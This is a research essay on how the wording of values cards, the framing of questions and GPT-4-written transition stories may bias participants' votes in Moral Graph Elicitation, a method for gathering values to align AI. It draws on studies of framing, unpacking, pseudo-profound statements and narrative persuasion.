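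Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with ten times as many people and found almost no effect. Concrete statements averaged 3.57 and abstract ones 3.54 among 246 students in Britain and the United States, and 3.66 and 3.63 among 220 people online. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but neither was statistically significant, even though each study had a better than 95% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original.

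Hansen, who advised on the replication, suggested that statements about Switzerland might feel remote to British and American readers, which could weaken the effect. Henderson and colleagues therefore also wrote local versions, for instance replacing a claim about Hamburg's bridges with one about London's surveillance cameras, but using local statements made no difference.

This is good evidence that changing a verb has little effect. It is weaker evidence about values cards, where "respect for what they need" and "requests for advice" differ much more than "is by" and "wrote" do.

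Studies of advertising used bigger contrasts, but their results conflict. *When it Pays to be Clear*, by Van Horen, Wänke and Mussweiler, reports three laboratory experiments and one in a natural setting, in which feeling uncertain made people find concretely advertised products more appealing. The concrete and abstract versions had similar content. People voting on what to say to a girl considering an abortion may well feel uncertain, which would favour the concrete card.

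However, Schellekens, Verlegh and Smidts found that abstract recommendations from other consumers had more influence on what people intended to buy, according to *Want to convince?* (2010), a summary from the University of Chicago. Wakslak and Smith argue in *Using Abstract Language Signals Power* that abstract language makes a speaker seem powerful, which may explain the result. But a values card has no visible speaker, so this effect may not apply.

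### Splitting a category into its parts

A card can also spell out what a general phrase covers. "Signs of distress" might become "tears, long silences and other signs of distress". Psychologists call this unpacking, and it markedly affects judgments of probability.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than that the person died of "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover exactly the same deaths. In the theory, each description has a degree of support, *s*, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

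*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Unpacking A into a list of specific cases increases *s*(A), because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes familiar ones more prominent. Unpacking B makes A seem less likely.

People might take the list as a hint from the researcher about what is likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had participants take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit clearly had nothing to do with family size, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%.

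Even experts seem to judge a hypothesis more likely when it is split into parts. *Auditor Probability Judgments* reports an experiment in which experienced staff of large international accounting firms judged what was likely to be true of a client. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its perceived likelihood.

If wisdom judgments worked the same way, unpacking could easily decide an edge. Suppose two cards each have a support of 10, so the vote is even. If unpacking one raises its support to 15, it gets 15/25, or 60%, of the vote. Unpacking both cards equally would restore the tie.

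Causes of death are alternatives, so each one listed adds a way for the statement to be true. But the policies on a values card are often things to attend to together, and a longer list gives voters more that they could object to. Unpacking a card resembles the probability experiments only when the card lists examples of a single policy, as with tears and silences.

The examples also have to be typical. Hadjichristidis and colleagues reported in 1999 that unpacking a category into unlikely members lowers its judged probability. A card that illustrates distress with an odd example might be judged less wise than a card with no example.

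### Vague statements that seem deep

All of this suggests that saying more should help a card, or at least not hurt it much. The main reason to expect the opposite is that readers can fill in a vague statement with their own beliefs.

In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and, a week later, a written profile. Every student got the same 13 statements, which came from an astrology book and included "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you". Every student accepted at least eight of the statements and rated the test good or perfect. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. It could also have raised the share of participants who said that a merged values card represented them well, since they were judging a general description after answering questions about themselves.

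Vague statements can also seem profound. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took sentences from websites that string impressive words together at random, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and asked people to rate how profound each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). In the first of their four studies, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated the sentences 2.6 on average, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3.

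Two further studies included meaningful statements. Some were motivational quotations in plain language, like "A wet person does not fear the rain", and some were mundane truths, like "Newborn babies require constant attention". In the third study, with 114 people, the random sentences averaged 2.72, the quotations 3.05 and the mundane truths 1.44. The 2.72 also covers some vague tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra. In the fourth study, the random sentences averaged 2.29 and the quotations 3.13.

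So nonsense easily beat clear statements that were uninteresting, but lost both times to clear statements that were interesting. This is fairly reassuring about values cards, which are usually about something that matters. The quotations also describe something concrete that readers can apply to almost anything, and a card could do the same.

People saw some depth in random sentences in all four studies, but there are reasons to discount their ratings. The scale had one option for "not profound" and four for degrees of profundity, so anyone who was unsure would tend to give a higher rating. The instructions also said that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked people to think about what each might mean. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have assumed that anything in a psychology study was meant to be meaningful. They mainly wanted to find out which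 people fall for such sentences, as did most later researchers. None of the four studies tested the effect of making a meaningful statement vaguer, which is what one would need to know for values cards.

Some of the effect would also disappear in a vote between two cards, because a voter who is generous to everything gives neither card an advantage. People who gave high ratings to the random sentences tended to give high ratings to the quotations too (correlations of 0.38 and 0.43), and some even found the mundane truths profound. Mistaking vagueness for depth could change a result, but people seem to differ less predictably in how prone they are to this. The gap between a person's ratings of quotations and of nonsense was only weakly related to their score on a reasoning test in the third study, and not reliably related in the fourth.

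Another reason for caution is that Pennycook and colleagues told participants that "profound" means having deep meaning and "great and broadly inclusive significance", a definition that favors general statements over narrow ones. The word "wiser" may have the same effect in the moral graph, because the Meaning Alignment Institute uses it as a proxy for "more comprehensive", and a value stated in general terms appears to cover more.

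### Whether cards make people be specific

Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the top-ranked statements in a rival method, Collective Constitutional AI, are often "vague or vapid", such as "The AI should always do the right thing". Anthropic tried this method in 2023. Members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot on Polis, an online platform, and voted on one another's proposals. Polis looks for statements that have support across groups with different opinions.

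The complaint is plausible, because almost nobody will vote against doing the right thing, and two people who vote for it may mean opposite things by it. But not all the examples fit it. Another statement listed as coming from the process was that the AI should rectify historical injustices and systemic biases in its algorithms, which is much more specific and controversial.

Their argument that specific values are easier to apply is stronger. In one of their examples, a parent asks for help because a child refuses to take Ritalin. At each turn of the conversation, they had the language model Claude 2.1 pick the most relevant principle from its constitution. It picked a principle about avoiding medical advice, and later one about preferring the response most supportive of "life, liberty, and personal security", which could mean siding with the child or with the doctor. A card that lists what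 to pay attention to would give the model more specific guidance.

However, they also claim that the policies on cards are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid", which some of their own cards contradict. "Inspiring Discipline" lists "strategies for instilling discipline", which repeats the title. "Religious Adherence" lists "actions that align with the user's religious beliefs". The participant behind that card accepted it only for fellow Christians, and people agree on vague comments in much the same way, each with a different case in mind. The card format requires GPT-4 to supply several policies but doesn't require them to be concrete. How concrete they are depends on the interview and on a prompt whose level of detail the organisers can adjust.

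Klingefjord and colleagues ran two Polis exercises with 300 Americans each, and started one with 25 opening answers from their own participants on the abortion question. They could have used these exercises to compare how specific each method's winning statements were, but they compared how people felt about the process instead.

The data from Klingefjord and colleagues may contain a better test of whether people favour detail. Their software merges two cards only if they have roughly the same level of detail, so a general and a detailed version of one idea can both stay in the pool. GPT-4 might then write a story that leads from one to the other. Votes on such pairs would come close to testing the effect of detail, although the story would still be an argument for one version. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report results for any such pairs.

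### A detailed card against a general one

Detail gives voters more to be impressed by and more to reject, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the topic. If a card has four policies and each puts off a different 5% of voters, one voter in five dislikes something on the card, whereas a vague phrase on the same topics might put off hardly anyone. When people vote on statements one at a time, this puts detailed statements at a serious disadvantage. It should matter less in a wisdom vote, because the other card also has policies, and a voter can dislike one line and still think that the person in the story learned something.

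The detailed card should therefore have a modest advantage on a subject like homework, where few people would object to any of the details. This advantage would come mostly from the number of sensible considerations the card lists, since the effect of concrete verbs did not replicate and the experiments above did not test padding. The general card could easily do better on abortion or religion, because voters on each side can read it their own way.

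Across all topics, a small bias towards the detailed card seems somewhat more likely than the reverse. The evidence is weak, as it comes from judgments of whether an answer is right, how probable an event is and how deep a sentence sounds. A single experiment in which people voted on whether the general or detailed version of the same value was wiser could overturn this conclusion.

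## How the wording of the question shifts moral judgments

The organisers of a wisdom vote have to word the context label and the question as well as the cards. Psychologists call it a framing effect when describing the same choice differently changes people's answers. They have tested for it in moral dilemmas for decades, and more recently in the judgments that developers collect to train AI.

### Same facts or different reasons

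The word "framing" covers two practices. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words. Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations.

Two cards might describe the same value for advising a friend in distress, in which the listener pays attention to whether the friend has finished talking. One card might list "the POINT until which I should stay quiet" and the other "the POINT after which I can speak". These are the same point, so a voter who thinks only one of the cards is wise has made a mistake. The cards might instead have the same list but different summaries, one mentioning that waiting keeps the friend from feeling rushed and the other that it leads to better advice. Both are true of the value, and a voter who prefers the second card may not have thought of that reason before.

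Emphasis can mislead, for instance if an organiser mentions only the reasons on one side. But a changed answer doesn't by itself show that anyone has made a mistake.

Writing two equivalent versions of a question is harder than it looks. In the best-known example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make that programme the better option, and that the effect disappeared when he specified exact numbers.

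### How often wording changes a verdict

In a classic experiment, published in 1996 as *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill had students read dilemmas such as the runaway trolley and rate how far they agreed with each option. The options mentioned either deaths or rescues, so some students read that throwing the switch would kill the one person on the side track, while others read that it would save the five on the main track. Students tended to agree more with an option when it mentioned saving people.

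The students had all the facts under both wordings, so this counts as equivalence framing. But it also involves some emphasis framing, because one wording mentions the single victim and the other mentions the five survivors. The students gave ratings, so a shift doesn't necessarily mean that someone reversed a verdict, since they may have only moved from mild to strong agreement.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 similar experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, and found an average effect of half a standard deviation. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect fell to 0.22 standard deviations. That is small, but if opinion were evenly split, it would raise approval from 50% to about 59%, which is easily enough to create an edge in a moral graph.

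Walter Sinnott-Armstrong took framing effects as evidence that people should not trust their moral intuitions without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the effects are too small to support that conclusion. She estimated that about four in five moral intuitions would stay the same if the question were framed differently.

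Most experiments show each person only one version of a question, so they cannot show exactly how many people are sensitive to the wording. Suppose 60% approve of an act in one wording and 40% in the other. At least 20% of people must be sensitive to the wording, but the figure could be as high as 100%, because everyone who approves in the first wording might disapprove in the second, and vice versa. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave the same people both versions, for four types of framing effect. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A weakness of this design is that people may remember their first answer and stick to it.

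The dispute matters less for a vote than for moral philosophy. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the count, so organisers mainly need to know the net shift, which the ordinary design measures well.

Some evidence also suggests that framing affects certain moral questions less than others. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses an experiment in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether a feature of a situation was morally relevant. This is encouraging for values cards, which list things worth attending to rather than verdicts on acts. However, voters in a wisdom vote rank two such lists, and they can agree that everything on both is relevant but still disagree about the ranking.

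Recruiting voters with training in ethics would probably not reduce the effects of wording much. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on versions of the trolley problem and the disease problem. Both the wording and the order of the cases affected philosophers as much as other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among those who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion beforehand. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists for five biases and found that they did slightly better than laypeople on some of them.

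### Changing answers when the wording stays the same

People also change their answers for no visible reason. A count of how many voters switch between two wordings will include these changes, so it is important to know how common they are.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years they stood to gain and how long they had waited. Each session had 60 pairs, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared repeatedly, but the patients switched sides and their features were reordered to make the repetition less obvious. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

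On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues say that people departed from their usual choice around 10–18% of the time, although their averages for the pairs that really divided participants range only from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

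Carelessness does not seem to explain this inconsistency. On the controversial pairs in the second study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6). They wavered most when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. Votes between two sensible values may often be similarly close.

Some participants may also have changed how they weighed the patients' features. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each of a person's sessions, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs. For a simulated participant who always followed one rule, the figure was about 89%, so the modelling accounts for only part of the disagreement.

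A rate of 14% understates how often two answers will differ. Someone who makes the same choice 86% of the time will give two different answers on about 24% of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average across participants is lower, at about 20%, because some people always give the same answer. So if a researcher asked people a divisive question in two wordings and one in five gave different answers, that would not be evidence that the wording mattered. The effect of wording is the rate at which answers change when the question is reworded minus the rate at which they change when it is repeated in the same words.

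Instability and framing also affect a vote differently. If 60% of voters favour one value, and everyone has a 12% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer, the expected vote is about 58% to 42%. The same value still wins by a smaller margin, and adding voters makes that result more secure. But a wording that pushes people in one direction can change the winner, however many people vote.

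### Framing in the data used to train AI

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should check whether people's ratings express preferences at all before combining them. Their proposed checks include testing whether a person gives the same answer when an item is repeated at a different time, or reworded without changing its meaning.

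The researchers checked the effect of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one version and 0 in the other.

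The results for each pair show why the average matters as well as the number of people who changed.

| Pair | Difference between average ratings | People who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 0.0 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 1.1 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 14.9 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two software requests, but the differences went in both directions and the average hardly changed. This looks more like instability in people's ratings than a consistent effect of wording. The average did change for the reactor pair, so that pair is the best candidate for a framing effect.

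But the two reactor requests may not be equivalent. One is about ignoring alarms while speeding up the reaction, and the other is about suppressing automatic shutdown to get more power. A careful rater could think one more dangerous. The two Goldman Sachs questions also differ, since one is about executives' degrees and the other is about where the chief executive studied, and people rated both as nearly harmless. The dataset also has no cases of the same person rating an identical request twice, so nobody can say how much of the 16.7% would have appeared with no change of wording.

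In another dataset, PRISM, some people rated identical exchanges more than once. One person scored the same polite reply to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100. However, 44 such cases were selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they can't show how often people rate the same exchange inconsistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters in PluriHarms judged requests less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the result in one direction. The pattern could also arise because people who rate almost everything as very harmful have little room to be inconsistent. If so, dropping inconsistent voters would partly select for strict ones.

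They also ran their own small survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of equivalent requests on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other. With two tests, there is about a 10% chance of at least one significant result even if wording has no effect.

The survey's figures are also hard to reconcile. About 13% of participants, or two people, differed by 15 points or more on either pair. Even if the other thirteen all moved nearly 15 points in the same direction, those two would have had to move by at least 35 points to produce an average shift of 17.7. One of the pairs was the software pair, for which the average moved by only 1.1 points among 90 raters in PluriHarms, whereas both average shifts in the survey were more than 5 points. With so few people and only two pairs,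 the survey is useful for showing how to run the check, but it provides almost no evidence about how large framing effects usually are.

### The context label and the word "wiser"

Developers who poll people on moral dilemmas to train an AI choose the wording before anyone votes. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) lists question framing as one of their three key choices, along with which features to put to a vote and which voters to sample. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the organisers left part of the framing to a language model, which wrote the context labels.

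These labels almost inevitably emphasize one part of a situation over others. The girl considering an abortion can accurately be described as someone in distress, which brings comfort to mind, or as someone facing a decision she can't reverse, which brings careful thought to mind. A value about weighing the consequences might lose under the first label and win under the second, and the voters could be right both times, because the method treats wisdom as relative to a context. But developers would be making a mistake if they applied a result obtained under one label to every conversation like hers.

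A test for plain error would need two labels that describe exactly the same situations, such as "When advising someone in distress" and "When giving advice to someone in distress". The votes would probably differ little between them, but a language model could easily produce both labels for different stories. Comparing them would show how much votes vary when only the label's wording changes.

The question itself raises a different problem. It asks whether the person in the story became wiser, so "yes" always favours the value at the end of the story. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. These people would favour whichever card GPT-4 had placed second, regardless of its content.

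Organisers could easily test two effects of wording. "The second value is wiser than the first" and "the first value is less wise than the second" mean the same thing, so a voter who accepts one should accept the other. Showing each version to half the voters would reveal whether people react to the unflattering phrase "less wise". It would not balance out the habit of agreeing, because agreeing with either version favours the second value. To do that, half the voters would need to see the opposite claim, that the second value is less wise than the first, so that habitual agreement counted against the second value as often as for it.

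The answer options matter too. If the only options are "yes", "no" and "not sure", a "no" might mean that the person became less wise or that the change made no difference. The four options in the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report distinguish these two meanings.

Consistency checks would also miss differences in what voters take "wiser" to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, but the total will still mix two different judgments. Similarly, a voter might take "wiser" to mean "calmer" or "more experienced" rather than "more comprehensive", and would keep that interpretation in every reworded version of the question. To detect this, organisers would have to ask some voters what they meant by their answers.

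## Stories in which someone grows wiser

GPT-4 wrote each transition story in Moral Graph Elicitation to make a move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom. The wording of a values card can also make a value look wiser than it is, but that effect may be unintentional.

Klingefjord and colleagues published one of these stories in full, with the notes GPT-4 made before writing it. The narrator moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", and voters endorsed the change.

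### From discipline to curiosity

GPT-4 produced the story in four steps, each with its own prompt or prompts:

1. It named what both values were really about. The reason for instilling discipline, it answered, had been to foster a sense of achievement and personal growth.
2. It described what had become clearer about the first value, which was that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.
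3. It revised the old attentional policies one at a time. For example, "strategies for instilling discipline" gave way to guiding people towards their passions.
4. It turned the notes into a story.

These prompts don't let GPT-4 answer that the two values serve different ends, or that a person would lose something by giving up the first. A language model that has to say what a change clarified will nearly always come up with something. The notes are therefore the best case GPT-4 could make for the change, not evidence that the change is good.

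The finished story has eight sentences and 113 words. The narrator used to think discipline was the key to success, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy, a shared interest, led to hours of eager research. The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to growth and achievement in a "more enjoyable and sustainable way".

The table separates the reasons in the story from the details that make curiosity more attractive without supporting it.

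| What happens | Reason a voter could assess | What else favours curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator sticks to routines and feels exhausted | Relying on discipline can wear people out | Nothing good comes of the discipline |
| The narrator's eyes light up while talking to a friend | Interest can arise without effort | The scene is pleasant, and it echoes a line on the "Igniting Curiosity" card |
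| The narrator does research for hours without forcing it | Interested people work hard unprompted | The subject is a hobby the narrator already liked |
| The narrator draws a conclusion | Curiosity serves the same goal better than discipline | The narrator "realizes" this, as if it were a fact |

Some details are both real considerations and storytelling devices. Some kinds of discipline do exhaust people, but GPT-4 could as easily have described someone exhausted by chasing every new interest. A detail is probably a device if it would fit just as well in a story where the character changed in the opposite direction.

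The reasons are also weaker than the story makes them seem. A burst of enthusiasm doesn't show that curiosity is sustainable, and the narrator never achieves anything in astronomy. The notes were more careful, since they compared curiosity with "discipline alone" and included the caveat that people can find inspiring examples in both. The narrator, however, reports needing no discipline at all. That is close to the definition of "wiser", under which someone who has learned the new value no longer needs the old one, so the narrator is asserting what voters are supposed to judge.

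GPT-4's choice of narrator could also produce a misleading edge in the graph, even if every voter judged the story correctly. Voters judge whether this narrator became wiser, and the right answer may well be yes, since someone worn out by routines probably should spend more time on astronomy. But the graph records their answer as a judgment about the two values whenever motivation is an issue, including in the trial's question about the boy who refuses to do his homework. He may already have plenty of curiosity, just not about homework. A different narrator, who had dropped one hobby after another, might have grown wiser by learning discipline.

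### How stories persuade

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a story might persuade people when an argument would not. People absorbed in a plot tend to stop thinking of objections. They may identify with a character and take on that character's point of view, or they may copy characters who do well.

Absorption probably matters less for transition stories than for films, because readers have little time to become absorbed in 113 words. The theory also predicts that people object more when they know they are evaluating an argument, and the ballot instructions are to evaluate the narrator's change.

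A more serious possibility is that many readers recognised themselves in the narrator, because the story is in the first person and the software chose stories close to each participant's own value. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small edits to accounts of everyday disputes had relatively little effect on four language models' verdicts, but that retelling the same conflict from another point of view had a large effect. Nobody has run the equivalent test on voters, which would only require rewriting a transition story in the third person.

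Stories change minds, compared with no message. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found that exposure to a story correlated with beliefs that matched it (r = 0.17, 37 studies) and with matching attitudes (r = 0.19, 40 studies). If opinion were evenly split, a correlation of 0.19 would raise agreement from 50% to roughly 65%.

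In *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in 63 experiments on radio, television and film. Stories moved people by an average of 0.24 standard deviations compared with no message or an unrelated one, which would raise agreement from 50% to about 59%.

Written stories may do less. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 9,330 participants, found an overall correlation of only 0.063 between stories and persuasion. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Transition stories are printed, so this is the closest of the three results in format, though changing someone's health habits is harder than getting them to approve of a stranger's change of heart.

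All these figures are for stories in general, so they include the effect of any reasons the stories contain. Isolating the effect of the plot requires comparing a story with a message that has the same content but no plot. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such experiments. The stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so the true advantage could be large or nonexistent. Some other researchers have found that stories change attitudes, but not beliefs, more than plain messages do.

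A story's effect may also depend on the kind of judgment people are making. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, another meta-analysis of health messages, links statistics with beliefs and attitudes, which it treats as based mainly on thinking, and stories with intentions, which it treats as based more on feeling. Judging whether a narrator is wise is more like forming a belief about them than intending to do something. If this is right, a story should help less on the ballot than in a campaign to get people to exercise.

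Rahmani and colleagues also note that few experiments show stories changing people's broad values, as opposed to their attitudes on the specific issue in the story. But a story could still affect a vote without changing the voter's values, because the voter only has to approve of one change by one narrator.

It is also unclear which parts of a story persuade people. De Graaf, Sanders and Hoeken (2016) reviewed the research on health stories in *Characteristics of narrative interventions and health effects*, and found such varied features and effects that they called for more work on which features matter. The exhaustion and delight in the curiosity story look like persuasive devices, but there is no good estimate of how many votes they add.

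### People who have changed sides

The narrator of a transition story is a convert, and people may trust converts more than those who have always held the same view. Admitting a mistake is embarrassing, and people can lose friends or income by doing it, so the admission suggests sincerity. In a 1975 experiment by John Levine and Ronald Valle, people rated a reformed alcoholic who spoke against drinking more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller.

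Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, tested this with excerpts from a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later came to support them. Each of 727 American adults watched one of three versions. In the first, Lynas only described the crops' benefits. In the second, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths, and gave his current ones. The third added his explanation that he had changed his mind after realising that his opposition was at odds with his respect for climate science, and then reading more of the research.

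People who saw either conversion version rated Lynas's arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than people who saw the first version, but they did not find him reliably more credible. Since people who rated the arguments as stronger also had more favourable attitudes to the crops, Lyons and colleagues conclude that conversion messages work by making arguments seem stronger. In a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Lyons says the two-sided message was more effective than a straightforward argument.

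The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The direct and indirect effects in the paper add up to a total difference in attitudes of about 0.11 standard deviations for the second version and 0.17 for the third. The main tables include no test of whether these totals differ from zero. Participants also gave their attitudes before they rated the arguments, so some may have called the arguments strong because they already agreed with the conclusion. Of those who saw the first version, 54% thought that Lynas had changed his mind, even though he didn't mention it, which would have made the three groups more alike.

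If the results are right, explaining how Lynas changed his mind made his arguments seem no stronger than just saying that he had. That is awkward for transition stories, because Klingefjord and colleagues' method relies on voters assessing the explanation to tell a gain in wisdom from a mere change. The experiment used one speaker and one topic, so it can't show that people generally ignore such explanations, but it does show that a before-and-after structure can have an effect without one.

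Unlike the curiosity narrator, Lynas also stated his old beliefs and answered them. Earlier research suggests that messages which rebut the other side are more persuasive than one-sided messages. A voter who found his arguments stronger for that reason would have been responding to their content. GPT-4's narrator gives no argument for discipline beyond having once believed in it, so there is nothing to rebut. The narrator is also fictional, and so risked nothing by changing.

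### Why voters might need a story

Organisers still have a reason to keep the stories. The definition of "wiser" is about a process of learning, which two cards side by side do not describe. A story at least gives all voters the same change to judge. Without one, each voter would have to imagine how someone might get from one value to the other, and their versions would differ.

A story also shows the values in use. "Opportunities to guide the user towards their passions" is fairly abstract, but a story can make it concrete by describing someone who stays up reading about astronomy. Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants find it hard to judge which value is wiser, but that they managed it when they had a story.

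Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in thinking that people can justify a moral view by showing that moving to it from a particular earlier view corrects a mistake or an omission. They don't have to derive the view from an ultimate principle. On this account, the story is the argument, because the move is what needs justifying. The narrator's exhaustion would then count as evidence that living by discipline left something out, and removing every feeling from the story would remove part of what the narrator learned.

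This is a good defence of true stories, but it works less well for invented ones, because no real person was exhausted by discipline or rescued by astronomy. An invented story can still be useful, like a thought experiment, by prompting readers to compare it with their own lives. But then the evidence comes from the readers' experience, and a vivid story may lead them to recall only the experiences that fit it.

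Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear one another's reasons before they decide. They report that 70.3% of participants agreed they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. However, GPT-4 generated the reasons in the stories. The cards began with other participants, but those participants did not need to have made the move the story described or to agree with the reasons given for it.

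Participants drew no edge between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which is some sign that they could tell a gain in wisdom from a change of subject. This would count strongly in the stories' favour if GPT-4 had written a persuasive story for that pair and participants had rejected it, but the paper does not report whether this happened. The software wrote stories only for pairs that another prompt had judged plausible, so participants may never have seen one for this pair.

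### Arguments and cases without a plot

Organisers could give voters the reasoning without the narrator. An argument for the same change might be: "Discipline and curiosity are both ways to help someone grow and achieve things. People who are curious keep working without having to force themselves. So someone who attends to curiosity no longer needs to attend to discipline." This contains every important reason in the story in about 40 words, and its possible flaws are much easier to see. For example, the last sentence doesn't follow if some necessary work is boring.

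A neutral case would keep the concrete situation but leave out the verdict. It might describe two parents of the boy who won't do his homework. One looks for role models and strategies that could teach him discipline, and the other watches for what excites him. Voters would then decide whether the second parent needs what the first one attends to. An advantage of this version is that it uses the situation the developers care about. But voters would have to do more, because they must predict how things would turn out, and the description doesn't include anything either parent might have learned.

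In its original design, from August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to ask participants directly whether another value was more comprehensive than their own, without a story. Neither the paper nor the October 2023 report compares votes collected that way with votes collected using stories, so the claim that people need the stories rests on the organisers' experience.

An argument might well win fewer votes than a story. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning with no emotional resonance often fails to change people's moral positions, because they base them largely on intuition and feeling. But the organisers aren't trying to maximise approval. If voters approve of a change in a story and reject it as an argument, they may have misunderstood the argument or recognised that it was unsound.

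A bare argument wouldn't guarantee that people voted on the reasons either. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with an argument. A transition story contains implicit advice, since the narrator starts with one value and ends up happy with the other. An argument for only one of the values does too. Of the three formats, only the neutral case gives voters no hint of which answer to expect, provided the writer describes both parents equally well.

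The best test would check whether stories teach people, as intended, to distinguish a value that plausibly replaces another from one that is merely about something else. Organisers could collect pairs of both kinds, have several people classify them independently, and then give different voters a story, an argument or a neutral case for each pair. If stories help people understand "wiser", the voters who read them should approve more pairs of the first kind and fewer of the second. If stories mainly persuade, those voters should approve more of both.

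### Using participants' own changes of mind

Klingefjord and colleagues think using real stories from participants' interviews would make the process more legitimate and harder to manipulate. The abortion interview they published contains such a story. The participant once thought she was pregnant while at college, and says she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about myself". She remembers being scared and worried, and not having considered the full outcome of her actions. She says she has since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice.

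Unlike the astronomy story, this account describes a real event and a serious choice, and the participant would presumably stand by it. Voters could reasonably treat it as evidence that a change like this can feel like growth to the person who makes it.

But the account would be difficult to use because it is scattered over several replies to GPT-4's questions. Someone would have to edit it into a story, and if GPT-4 did that, many of the same devices could return. The account also doesn't connect two cards in the graph. The participant never described moving from her own card, "Religious Adherence", to the value that others judged wiser, "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. The interviewer asked people about times when they had lived by a value, not times when they had given one up, so most interviews may contain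 no transition. Even if the organisers added that question, 500 people might not supply a story for every pair.

Real stories would also vary more in quality than generated ones. GPT-4 writes every story with about the same fluency, whereas some people can describe a turning point vividly and others would say only that they got older and saw things differently. In an August 2023 post, the institute raised the concern that asking people to articulate values favours those who are better at introspection. With real stories, that advantage would affect how other people vote as well as the storyteller's own card. A value common among people who write well could then win more votes than an equally wise value whose supporters write less well.

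Knowing that a story is true may not make it much more or less persuasive. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they tested whether fictional stories persuade differently from true ones. True stories can also mislead readers about how a change usually turns out. People who gave up discipline for curiosity and failed their exams are less likely to offer the change as an example of growing wiser, and those who later changed back would describe the return to discipline as growing wiser.

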